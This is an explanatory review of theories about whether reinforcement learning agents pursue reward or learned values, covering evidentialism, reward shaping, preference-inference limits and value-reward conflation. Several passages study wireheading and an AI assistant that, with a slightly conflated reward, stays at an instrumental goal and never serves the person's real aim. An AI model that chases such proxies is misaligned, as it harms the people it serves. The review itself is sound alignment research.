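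In economics, a utility function both ranks the outcomes a person wants and is the quantity the person maximises. This works as long as economists take people's preferences as given. But a utility function can't explain how people came to have those preferences, because they would have needed some other metric to learn them.

### Whether agents still optimize reward

De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward as such. But he rejects the idea that reward only shapes an agent, and gives two reasons for thinking that agents also optimize it.

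One reason is that an agent which keeps learning has to divide its time between what already works and what might work better. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while an untried lever has a 30% chance of always giving 1 and a 70% chance of always giving 0. Trying the new lever once lowers the expected reward for that pull from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.2. If it gives 1, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on every later pull, so the expected gain is 0.15 per remaining pull. Trying the new lever is therefore worthwhile if at least two pulls remain afterwards.

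To make this calculation, the agent has to use the same unit to measure what it might learn and what it would give up. De Font-Reaulx argues that this requires reward to be something the agent optimizes, not just something that pushes it towards certain outcomes.

However, agents can explore without comparing the worth of information with the worth of a payoff. Under one common rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest stored value but occasionally picks one at random. A policy network explores during training because it gives some probability to actions other than the most likely one. So the argument covers agents that explore when the information is worth more than the payoff they give up, but not every agent that keeps learning.

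His other reason comes from neuroscience. To choose between a restaurant meal and a theatre ticket, a brain has to compare two very different things. According to the *common currency* hypothesis, which de Font-Reaulx describes as the dominant view, the brain represents both values as amounts of a single quantity. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* cites as evidence recordings from single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. These cells responded to the value of the drink on offer, regardless of its taste.

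Juechems and Summerfield themselves favour a different account, in which the brain tracks each need separately and acts on whichever is greatest. Even if there is a common currency, that currency may not be reward. The animal hasn't drunk anything when it chooses, so the cells must be tracking a forecast of what the drink will be worth, which is closer to a learned value than to a reward. The finding supports de Font-Reaulx only if rewards correct these forecasts afterwards.

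Both arguments mostly concern agents that are still learning. De Font-Reaulx accepts that when training ends, the agent's basic target states and its guesses about which states lead to reward stop changing. The agent may still find new ways to reach those target states. But it no longer has to balance further learning against present payoffs, and a policy network without a critic may not represent any common currency. The success metric explains how such an agent got its target states, but those states are now its only goal.

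But an agent can keep learning after its network stops changing. After training, the lever-pulling network with a memory still used reward to decide what to aim at, so its success metric still mattered.

A commenter on Turner's essay makes a similar division, and advises speaking separately of the learning algorithm's target and the policy's. In *think carefully before calling rl policies agents*, Turner also recommends replacing "reward" with "reinforcement" and "optimal policy" with "reinforcement-maximizing policy", so that the terms don't suggest that the policy seeks reward.

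This vocabulary makes it harder to assume that the policy must share the algorithm's target. But it leaves open whether the policy has a target and, if so, what it is. The division is also hard to apply to an agent that never stops learning, because its policy changes with every action.

### The puzzle of reward

In the textbook account, reward both corrects the agent's value estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise. In his talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, given at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on 1 May 2026, de Font-Reaulx asked what could play both roles in humans. A signal that corrects our estimates should be simple enough to be innate, like the pleasure of a sweet taste, but what we ultimately try to achieve seems to go far beyond such signals. He calls this the *puzzle of reward*.

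*Nativism* holds that reward consists of simple signals triggered innately by things such as calorie-rich food, sex and bodily harm. Other things, such as a 20-dollar bill, acquire value because they predict the innate triggers. This view fits temporal-difference learning well. In temporal-difference learning, a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese raises its estimate of the sound's value. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine activity tracks these corrections.

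De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism turns love, science and the pursuit of greatness into mere means of getting innate reward signals. It also implies that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signal. But people regard behaviour like this, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and they can resist it when they think about it. (Schroeder's theory of desire avoids the difficulty with the button, because on his theory people want whatever triggers the signal.)

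A nativist could answer the objection about science by adding to the list of innate rewards. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe monkeys that spent long periods solving puzzles without any external reward, and studies in which useless information produced brain responses similar to those for food. This suggests that curiosity may be innate. Molinaro and Collins still doubt that evolution could account for everything people find rewarding, such as finishing a sudoku. But if people innately like making progress at things in general, evolution need not have made sudoku itself rewarding.

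### Rewards that depend on goals

The alternative to nativism is that a person's goals determine what counts as a reward. Juechems and Summerfield start from the fact that nature has no equivalent of a video game's score, which the game can send directly to an artificial player. An apple gives an animal only a taste, and the animal has to work out what the taste is worth. A hamburger, for example, is worth less to someone who has just eaten, is nervous about an exam or is a vegetarian.

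To explain this, they extend an existing model of hunger and thirst. In the model, the body has a desired level, or *setpoint*, for each need, and reward is the amount by which an action brings the body closer to its setpoints:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal is one unit short of food and three units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the setpoints is √(1² + 3²), or 3.16. A unit of water reduces this to √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, and so gives a reward of 0.93. A unit of food would give only 0.16. If the animal keeps drinking, the second unit of water gives 0.82 and the third gives 0.41. A fourth would take it past the setpoint and give −0.41. The reward for a unit of water therefore depends on how much the animal still needs.

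Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and careers. On this account, a student who wants to be a lawyer adopts that goal without comparing every possible future to see which is most rewarding. Passing an exam is then rewarding because it brings her closer to the goal. They cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could have earned more by working longer.

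They also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. The participants gave about as much weight to the imbalance between the animals as to the numbers on offer. Activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the rules paid for balance, so a person who cared only about money would also have balanced the zoo. Juechems and Summerfield concede that this limits what the study can show, and that setpoints don't explain everything, since animals go on eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs.

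Molinaro and Collins define reward as a signal of how well an agent is doing at its current goal. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing. Finding the friends is a reward only for the first skier. In one experiment they cite, when the items people had to choose from were more valuable, people were faster at choosing the best one but slower at choosing the worst.

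On this view, reward and learned values both depend on a person's goal, so the goal is neither a reward function nor a set of learned values. But this doesn't explain where goals come from. Setpoints for food and water can be innate, but a wish to climb a mountain presumably isn't. If people choose goals for the reward they expect, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs might lead to simple goals, which then require more complicated ones, and that people also take goals from friends and advertising. But they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed".

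Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal like any other choice based on value. People can learn a goal's value from experience, predict it or infer it from what others pursue, and they also favour goals they are getting better at reaching. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that this account is circular, because reaching a goal brings reward, which makes the person more likely to choose that goal again. They think the circularity may be a real feature of the mind and suggest that it could help explain habits and addiction.

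A loop like this could sustain a goal, but something else has to start it. If it starts with hunger and thirst, then becoming a lawyer is ultimately a way of getting food and drink, the same difficulty nativism faced. If it starts with imitation or chance, people may have no deeper reason for their goals. Juechems and Summerfield can accept this, since they think goal-setting is probably at least partly arbitrary. De Font-Reaulx thinks that people learn their goals and that learning requires something to aim at, so he can't accept it.

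### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own solution, *evidentialism*, is that reward signals are evidence about a different quantity, *basic value*, which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. He compares this to sight, in which light on the retina changes our estimate of an object's distance, not of the light itself. Similarly, the pleasant taste of a doughnut is evidence that it is worth eating. Reading that it contains 600 calories can then make us want it less, even if we don't taste it again.

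Basic value replaces reward in the sum that defines the return, so a state value becomes the total basic value the agent can expect from that state onward.

In the formal model, an unknown quantity θ (theta) determines the basic value u of every step. The agent never observes θ, but after each step it observes a reward signal o, whose probability depends on θ. It uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ.

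For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a dessert is worth eating. It believes that 80% of desserts worth eating taste sweet, compared with 20% of the others. One sweet bite raises the probability to 80%. If the agent then learns that the dessert contains saccharin, which would make it taste sweet whether or not it is worth eating, the taste is no longer evidence and the probability returns to 50%. This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead. If it pressed a button to produce a signal, the signal would appear whatever the basic value was, so it would not be evidence about that value.

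The agent doesn't have to calculate probabilities, however. It can use o instead of r in the ordinary temporal-difference rule. De Font-Reaulx gives a condition under which this works, which is that the signal has to be right on average for each kind of step:

E[ o | s, a, s′ ] = u(s, a, s′)

If this holds and the agent keeps its value estimates in a table, the estimates converge to the correct values under the usual conditions for temporal-difference learning. Suppose leaving the corridor has a basic value of 1, but the signal at the exit is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. With enough practice and a gradually falling learning rate, the estimates for an agent that walks straight out still settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

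They don't converge if the signal is systematically wrong. Suppose bumping into the wall in room 1 has no basic value but produces a signal of 0.5 each time. Bumping into it forever seems to be worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent learns to stay at the wall. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar.

The agent at the wall runs the same algorithm as an ordinary agent that gets a reward of 0.5 for bumping into walls. One could say that it seeks basic value but has a faulty signal, or that it seeks the signal and gets it. Nothing in the agent favours either description. In this version, evidentialism is a way of interpreting the agent and gives no new predictions about it.

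The agent that reasons about probabilities does differ, because learning about the saccharin changes what it does without any new reward. But it must start with beliefs about how its signals relate to basic value. It might think that bumping into the wall is worth 0.5, or that bumping is worth nothing and the signal is wrong by 0.5. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent can't learn which is true by bumping into the wall again. De Font-Reaulx's convergence result for this agent doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the agent's model is correct and its evidence isn't systematically misleading.

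Some other formal models separate an agent's target from the signals it receives. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent doesn't perceive its reward directly but can estimate it by running an experiment, which may take a lot of resources. De Font-Reaulx cites a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The robot's estimates can be right or wrong about what the person wants, but it is less clear what could make someone's estimates of basic value right or wrong.

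De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size, so his theory doesn't require anything in the world to correspond to that quantity. He imagines a man named Kurt who tries to maximise holiness. We could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* similarly claims that people can learn about their values through reward signals even though those values are no more part of the physical world than a fictional character is.

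This may be enough to explain what Kurt does, but the convergence result also requires a true θ, which sets the values that the agent's estimates approach. If there is no true θ, we can describe a person's values as changing but not as becoming more accurate. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate.

One could also object that evidentialism makes love a means to basic value, as nativism made it a means to food and sex. De Font-Reaulx replies that nothing is simply terminal or instrumental, because every motive aims at tracking expected basic value. The comparison with sight makes this more plausible. Seeing that a chair is two metres away represents its distance, and perhaps loving someone similarly represents their value rather than being a means of getting it.

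In a forum comment, paul dfr argues that, on this view, an agent that knows its signal may be wrong would rationally hesitate before doing anything irreversible, because later evidence might show that what it thought valuable wasn't. An agent that takes the signal itself as its target doesn't have this reason for caution.

### Values in the way a person divides up possibilities

In all these views, value is a quantity, whether reward, progress towards a goal or basic value. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what a person values lies instead in their *state space*, the set of situations and options they distinguish when making a decision. Someone planning tomorrow might ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay at home or go out, and which question they ask can change how they spend the day.

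Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings and choices fit her secular life. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?". She also counts days from sunset to sunset. These old distinctions affect what she does, although the rewards and expected values that guide her are now secular. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values.

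Aronowitz accepts that the state spaces of some artificial agents merely reflect values that lie elsewhere. She imagines a designer building three agents for hedge mazes, one to find the way out, one to trim the hedges and one to clear obstacles. For each agent, the designer picks the state space that leads to the most reward after subtracting a penalty for the computation it requires. The trimmer has to represent the height of the hedges, while the agent looking for the way out may need only a floor plan. Someone who saw the three state spaces could guess which agent had which job. But the designer derived each state space from a reward, so it contains no values beyond those in the reward.

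Aronowitz argues that human state spaces don't come from current rewards in this way. In one study she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French tends to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, and the French speakers were more likely to press the key at those moments. Language, upbringing and innate tendencies affect how people divide up the world, and revising those divisions whenever their values changed would take a lot of mental effort. So a state space has causes other than current rewards, and it can carry information about a person's values that those rewards lack. She thinks the best explanation of this is that the state space is part of valuing.

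The evidence counts against the claim that people derive their state spaces from their current rewards, but it doesn't show that state spaces contain values. Presumably French speakers don't care more than German speakers about objects changing direction. A scar carries information about an old injury and can make someone move differently, but it isn't an injury, and Masha's question about lunch might be similar. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment that has looked for a person's past values in their present state space.

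She also argues that her view gives better advice to people whose state spaces and rewards don't match. In one example, Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option that seems best for them. He knows that a visible coating on windows matters more to birds than the number of panes, but when he buys windows, he compares single and double panes. If his values are only in his rewards, he should change how he thinks about windows. On Aronowitz's view, he could instead conclude that he cares less about birds than he thought. In another example, Zaid doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. Aronowitz says this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will agree.

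Her conclusion is more convincing for Hamza, because people who never notice what would harm someone often don't care much about that person. It is less convincing for Zaid, because someone who learns from a colleague how to tell wines apart hasn't obviously gained a reason to care about wine.

It would help to know how Masha reacts when a friend points out her habit. If she readily switches to asking whether she wants something spicy, the old question was probably just a habit. If she would still rather not have cheese with her chicken, some of the old value has probably survived. But then the value also shows up as a preference between meals, which an ordinary theory of reward and expected value can represent.

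## Whether behaviour can tell a reward from the values it produces

Two people who disagree about whether an agent's goal is its reward function or its learned values may still predict the same behaviour if the environment never changes. Each can describe everything the agent does in their own terms, and the equations that link rewards to values ensure that both descriptions fit.

### A reward for any set of values

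Suppose an engineer inspects an agent that always steps forward through the corridor and finds stored values of 5, 2 and 7 for rooms 1, 2 and 3. These look like nonsense, because the correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. But they are exactly right for a different reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward for the step out of each room:

r(s) = V(s) − γV(s′)

Here s′ is the room the agent steps into. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2 for leaving room 1, 2 − 0.9 × 7 = −4.3 for leaving room 2, and 7 − 0 = 7 for going through the exit. An agent starting in room 1 and receiving these rewards would get a return of 3.2 − 0.9 × 4.3 + 0.81 × 7 = 5, the value stored for that room.

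The formula covers only the steps that the agent takes. If stepping back paid nothing, an agent in room 2 would do better to turn round, since 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 is more than 2. But nothing stops the engineer from choosing rewards for the other steps too. A penalty of 3 for each step back makes always stepping forward the best policy, and 5, 2 and 7 are then the values of that policy. The same method works for any policy and any set of values. (Where chance affects the next state, one subtracts its average discounted value.)

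State values that are wrong under one reward function are correct under another. For example, if a chess network overrates advanced pawns, we could describe it as correctly predicting a reward that includes a bonus for advanced pawns. Someone who has only watched the network play against the same opponents can't rule out that it received such a reward, although anyone who has read the training code knows it didn't.

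The reconstructed reward may be as complicated as the values, since it can need a separate number for every state. Ruling out complicated reward functions would not settle the matter, because even simple ones come in large families that lead to the same behaviour.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses for progress to help an agent learn, but some bonuses change what the agent should do. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes researchers who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

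In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. The agent can therefore gain a net reward of 1, over and over, by stepping forward and then back. If each step away from the goal also subtracts 3, the same round trip gives a net reward of −2.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like height on a hill. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

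F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When one adds up these bonuses along a route, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount, so it cancels. If the route ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(start) is left. Every such route from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment, unless one makes further assumptions about that environment.

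Suppose the designer of the corridor uses the correct state values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as the potentials, with 0 for the exit.

| Step | Original reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from room 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward from room 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward from room 3, through the exit | 1 | 0 |
| Back from room 1, into the wall | 0 | −0.081 |
| Back from room 2 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Back from room 3 | 0 | −0.190 |

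Someone who saw only the right-hand column would probably say the agent is avoiding backward steps rather than trying to get out. Yet the best policy is the same for both columns. With the bonus, that policy receives a reward of 0 at every step, so every room has a state value of 0. As Klassen notes, this makes learning easy, because the agent only needs to look at the next reward.

This is a problem for the learned-values view as well as the reward view. An agent trained on the original reward ranks room 3 above room 2 and room 2 above room 1, while an agent trained with the bonus ranks all three equally. Both walk straight out, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which ranking they have or which reward they received. They agree only on comparisons between steps from the same room. In room 2, for example, both rate stepping back 0.171 below stepping forward.

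Moving the exit would not help tell these two rewards apart, because the bonuses cancel along any route in any layout. Other ambiguities are easier to reduce. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites earlier work that narrowed down the possible rewards by combining an agent's behaviour on several tasks. The paper also characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

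### The same hint in the reward or in the stored values

A designer can tell an agent that room 3 is promising by adding a bonus to the reward or by giving the room a high stored value before training starts. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that these two methods have the same effect for a common type of learner.

His proof compares two agents that use *Q-learning*, a temporal-difference method for action values. After each step, Q-learning moves the action's stored value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. One agent receives the bonus F throughout training. The other receives no bonus, but its designer adds Φ(s) to the starting value of every action in each state s.

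Suppose the agent with the bonus starts with stored values of 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and both agents step back from room 2 to room 1. The agent with the bonus gets −0.171, so its stored value for that step falls from 0 to −0.0855. The other agent gets no reward, and its stored value for the step starts at 0.9. The best action in room 1 has a value of 0.81, which the discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 0.729. The stored value moves halfway from 0.9 to 0.729 and ends at 0.8145, so it also falls by 0.0855.

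Wiewiora showed by induction that if the two agents have the same experiences, their stored values for any action in a state s differ by Φ(s) at every later step. This difference is the same for every action in that state. Almost all reinforcement learning agents choose by comparing the actions available in their current state, and adding the same amount to each action's value doesn't affect that comparison. The two agents therefore have the same probability of taking each action at every stage of training.

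These agents have different reward functions and different stored values. Their goals therefore differ on the reward view, and also on the learned-values view, at least if the size of the values counts. But nothing the agents did could ever be evidence of that difference.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions of Wiewiora's proof unrealistically strict. The proof also assumes that the agent stores a separate number for every action in every state. Wiewiora left open what happens when there are too many states to store these numbers separately, as in any problem that needs a neural network.

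The equivalence explains why shaping rewards with the correct state values can fail to help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used these values as potentials on a 25-by-25 grid and reports that how much they helped depended on the agent's initial action values. In the corridor, if all the stored values start at 0, a forward step gives a reward of 0, so its value stays tied with that of the untried step back. If they start slightly below 0, the first forward step raises the value of stepping forward above that of stepping back, and the agent keeps going forward.

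### When only the final outcome counts

These results allow a reward at any step. If the agent cares only about the final outcome, its stored values have to satisfy much stricter conditions. John Wentworth works these out in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), starting from a *cache*, a store of results that a program keeps to avoid computing them again. In a cache of Fibonacci numbers, each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell there is an error without looking at the rest of the cache.

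Wentworth then describes a game in which a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5 (otherwise this move does nothing), add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Points depend only on the final number, and any rule can set how many each number is worth.

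From 23, these moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The value of having 23 with five turns left must therefore equal the highest of those four numbers' values with four turns left. This rule holds however the final number is scored, so if an agent's stored values break it, they can't be correct for any way of scoring.

The corridor values of 5, 2 and 7 fail a test of this kind. Suppose someone seals the exit, gives the agent a fixed number of steps and scores only the room it ends in. An agent in room 2 with at least one step left can reach room 3, so room 2 must be worth at least as much as room 3 will be after that step. If the stored values are 5, 2 and 7 at every step, room 2 has a value of 2 when it should have at least 7. No scoring of final rooms can produce these values, although rewards of 3.2, −4.3 and 7 did so when every step could earn a reward.

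One can also apply the test to choices alone. Wentworth's example is a system that always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. Values for the final snack can fit this behaviour only if all three are equal. With enough such cycles, everything must have the same value, and calling the system a maximiser no longer explains its behaviour.

People's learned values probably fail the test quite often. Wentworth points out that we acquire some of them from other people rather than from experience, as when someone tells us that broccoli is healthy. A person who accepts that spreading a certain message is very important may keep spreading it whether or not doing so serves anything else they want.

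But the test assumes that only the final outcome matters. One commenter gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants to act with honour and integrity all the time. Bob's choices could break Wentworth's conditions even if there is no mistake in his values. Wentworth also leaves out chance and approximation. He expects an agent whose values roughly fit the conditions to roughly maximise something, but he doesn't prove it.

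### A good planner with one goal or a poor planner with another

The discussion so far assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that we know how it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They define a *planner* as anything that turns a reward function into a policy, even one that does badly by that reward. An explanation of an agent's behaviour must therefore specify both a reward function and a planner. They point out that any reward function can fit any policy, given a suitable planner.

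For the agent that always steps forward in the corridor, these explanations all fit perfectly:

- It gets 1 for each forward step, and it always takes the step with the highest immediate reward.
- It gets no reward for anything, and it steps forward regardless.
- It loses 1 for each forward step, and it always takes the step with the lowest immediate reward.

It is tempting to reject such explanations as contrived and look for the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Any such program also determines the agent's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three explanations above need only a few lines more than that, which puts them among the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little. "It wants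 to get out and is good at it" is therefore about as simple as "it wants to stay in and is perfectly bad at it". (The proofs assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, since one could design a language that favours any answer.)

Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that any explanation of a person's behaviour we would find reasonable is more complicated than these explanations, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate such effects from what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture and support it by noting that people disagree about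 which choices are rational.

The reward view and the learned-values view also explain the same behaviour with different combinations of goal and planner. In the corridor, a farsighted agent that wants the reward of 1 always steps forward. So does a shortsighted agent that wants only to take the step with the highest stored action value, which in room 3 means choosing 1.00 over 0.81. The first explanation combines a simple goal with a capable planner, and the second combines a detailed goal with a planner that does almost nothing. If we can't use simplicity even to distinguish a goal from its opposite, it is unlikely to be enough to choose between these two explanations.

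According to Armstrong and Mindermann, watching the agent in more environments may not help, because we can always suppose that it plans badly in the new ones. They conclude that we need some assumption about how the agent plans that doesn't come from observing it. For people, this assumption has to be a judgement about what counts as reasonable. For artificial agents, the code can supply some of the assumption, for example by showing that the agent takes the action with the highest stored value. The code of a policy network without a critic is less helpful, since any planning it does is hidden in its learned weights.

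### Moving the exit and changing its reward

Testing whether an agent's goal is its reward or the values it has learned requires changing the environment, the reward or the time horizon, even if we make an assumption about how the agent plans.

Suppose a builder blocks the exit from room 3 and opens a doorway from room 1 into a new room 4, which has its own exit. The reward is still 1 for leaving and 0 otherwise. The correct values for rooms 1 to 4 are now 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 1, so the order of the three old rooms is reversed. An agent that plans with the new map and the reward function heads for room 4, while an agent that still acts on its old values walks to room 3 and bumps into the blocked exit.

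If the second agent is still learning, the difference doesn't last, because each bump lowers the stored value that led it there. A revaluation test therefore has to record what the agent does before any new training. Researchers have run such tests on animals and trained networks.

Walking to the blocked exit doesn't prove that the agent values room 3 for its own sake. An agent that wants to get out but doesn't know about the building work would do the same. A fair test has to give the agent a chance to find out about the change, but an agent that has only stored action values can't do that without further training.

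Changing the reward separates the agents in a similar way. Suppose the exit stays where it was but now gives a reward of −1 instead of +1. A planner that uses the current reward function will stay inside, while an agent that acts on action values it learned before the change, with learning switched off, will still leave.

An agent that combines planning with stored values may stay or leave, depending on how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agent at the blocked exit knows the new map and the reward function, but uses its old state values for the rooms where its plans stop, with 0 for room 4. From room 3, the new exit is four steps away. If the agent plans three steps ahead, no plan reaches the exit, and its best option is to stay, which scores 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. If it plans four steps ahead, it leaves, because the reward arrives on the fourth step and leaving scores 0.729, while staying scores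 0.9⁴ × 1, or about 0.656.

The agent's reward function and stored values are the same in both cases. With one more step of planning, it stops behaving as if room 3 were its goal and behaves as if getting out were. A single test of such a system shows whether the reward function or the stored values control its choice at that depth of planning and that distance from the reward. The result could be different at other depths or distances.

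### Collecting value as if it were reward

The claim that an agent's goal is its learned values can mean two things, which lead to very different behaviour. It can mean that the agent takes whichever action has the highest stored value. Or it can mean that the agent wants to be in rooms with high values for its own sake, and wants as much of this as it can get over time.

To see the difference, suppose an engineer installs the original state values as a reward for each step. The agent now gets 0.81 for each step that begins in room 1, 0.9 for each one in room 2 and 1 for each one in room 3, with nothing after it leaves. The agent can also wait where it is. If it leaves from room 3, it collects 1 for its last step. If it waits there forever, it collects

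1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

so it never leaves. Forbidding it to wait would hardly help, because going back and forth between rooms 3 and 2 still brings a return of about 9.5. The values that led the original agent out of the corridor keep this one inside.

Leaving and waiting both give an immediate reward of 1, so if the agent cared only about its next reward, it would have no reason to prefer either. Waiting becomes better the further ahead the agent looks.

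The same three numbers did no harm when the designer used them as potentials, because potential-based shaping rewards changes in value rather than value itself. Each step of waiting in room 3 then earns a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Waiting forever gives a discounted total of −1, while leaving gives 0, so the agent leaves.

### When a slight mixture is enough

Few designers would replace a reward entirely with values, but some values can easily get mixed into a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, asked how much damage a small mixture can do. Their example is an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that understood her would look for healthier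 ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

Their definition uses r for the reward that expresses what the person wants for its own sake, V* for the state values under the best policy, and r̂ for the reward that the AI system actually pursues. The system's reward *conflates* reward and value if

c · r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) · r(s) + β · V*(s)

for every state s. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only change the scale and the zero point. The number β, above 0 and at most 1, is the *degree of conflation*. At β = 0.1, the system's reward is nine parts true reward and one part value. Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step in the long run, without discounting, so here V* measures how far ahead of that average an agent gets by starting from a given state.

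Their example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1 and the *terminal goal* gives a large reward M. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move on. Trying to move on from the common state leads to the instrumental goal, but only with a small probability ε. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. The best policy is always to try to move on. The worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average reward of −1.

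Marklund and colleagues illustrate the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A full round then takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and gives a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. So the instrumental goal is nearly as valuable as the terminal goal, even though its reward is −1.

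| | True reward | Value | Reward at β = 0.10 | Reward at β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Average from always moving | 1.12 | | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Average from staying at the instrumental goal | −1 | | 0.78 | 1.66 |

The system still does what the person wants at β = 0.10, but at β = 0.15 it stays at the instrumental goal forever. This is the worst possible outcome for the person, even though the system's reward for the terminal goal is almost unchanged. The behaviour changes at a β of about 0.13, or about 0.002 if M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001.

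The main theorem is that, however small this minimum degree of conflation is, every policy that maximises the system's reward earns the person −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof works when ε is less than a third of the minimum degree and M is more than 9 divided by the square of that degree. For a degree of 0.01, that means ε below 1/300 and M above 90,000. The smaller numbers in the previous paragraph show that these conditions are stricter than necessary.

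Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the example that make a slight conflation harmful. One state has a high reward, but the agent can't visit it often. Another has a high value and the agent can visit it often, but it gives much less reward than the average. Without the first feature, the problem can disappear. If attempts to leave the common state always succeed (ε = 1) and M is 20, a full round takes three steps, and always moving remains the best policy at every degree of conflation, even β = 1.

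The corridor has both features, because the agent can go through the exit only once but can wait in room 3 forever. With a mixed reward, leaving from room 3 gives a return of (1 − β) × 1 + β × 1 = 1, and waiting forever gives 10β, so the agent stays if β is more than 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting gives 100β, and a β just over 0.01 is enough to keep the agent inside.

### How value gets into a reward

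Designers can conflate reward with value when they add bonuses for progress, but Marklund and colleagues focus on rewards learned from human choices. Researchers commonly show a person two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function on the assumption that the person compared only the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen after each clip, just as someone choosing between two cars considers how well they will age.

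Suppose the person judges each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Suppose also that each clip shows a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. This is the maximum degree of conflation, β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this learned reward produces the worst policy whenever M is more than about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

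People's feedback may also reflect an action's *advantage*, which is how good the action is compared with the best one available. The exact advantage is harmless as a reward, and in the corridor it gives the same rewards as potential-based shaping did. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when their reward only approximated the advantage.

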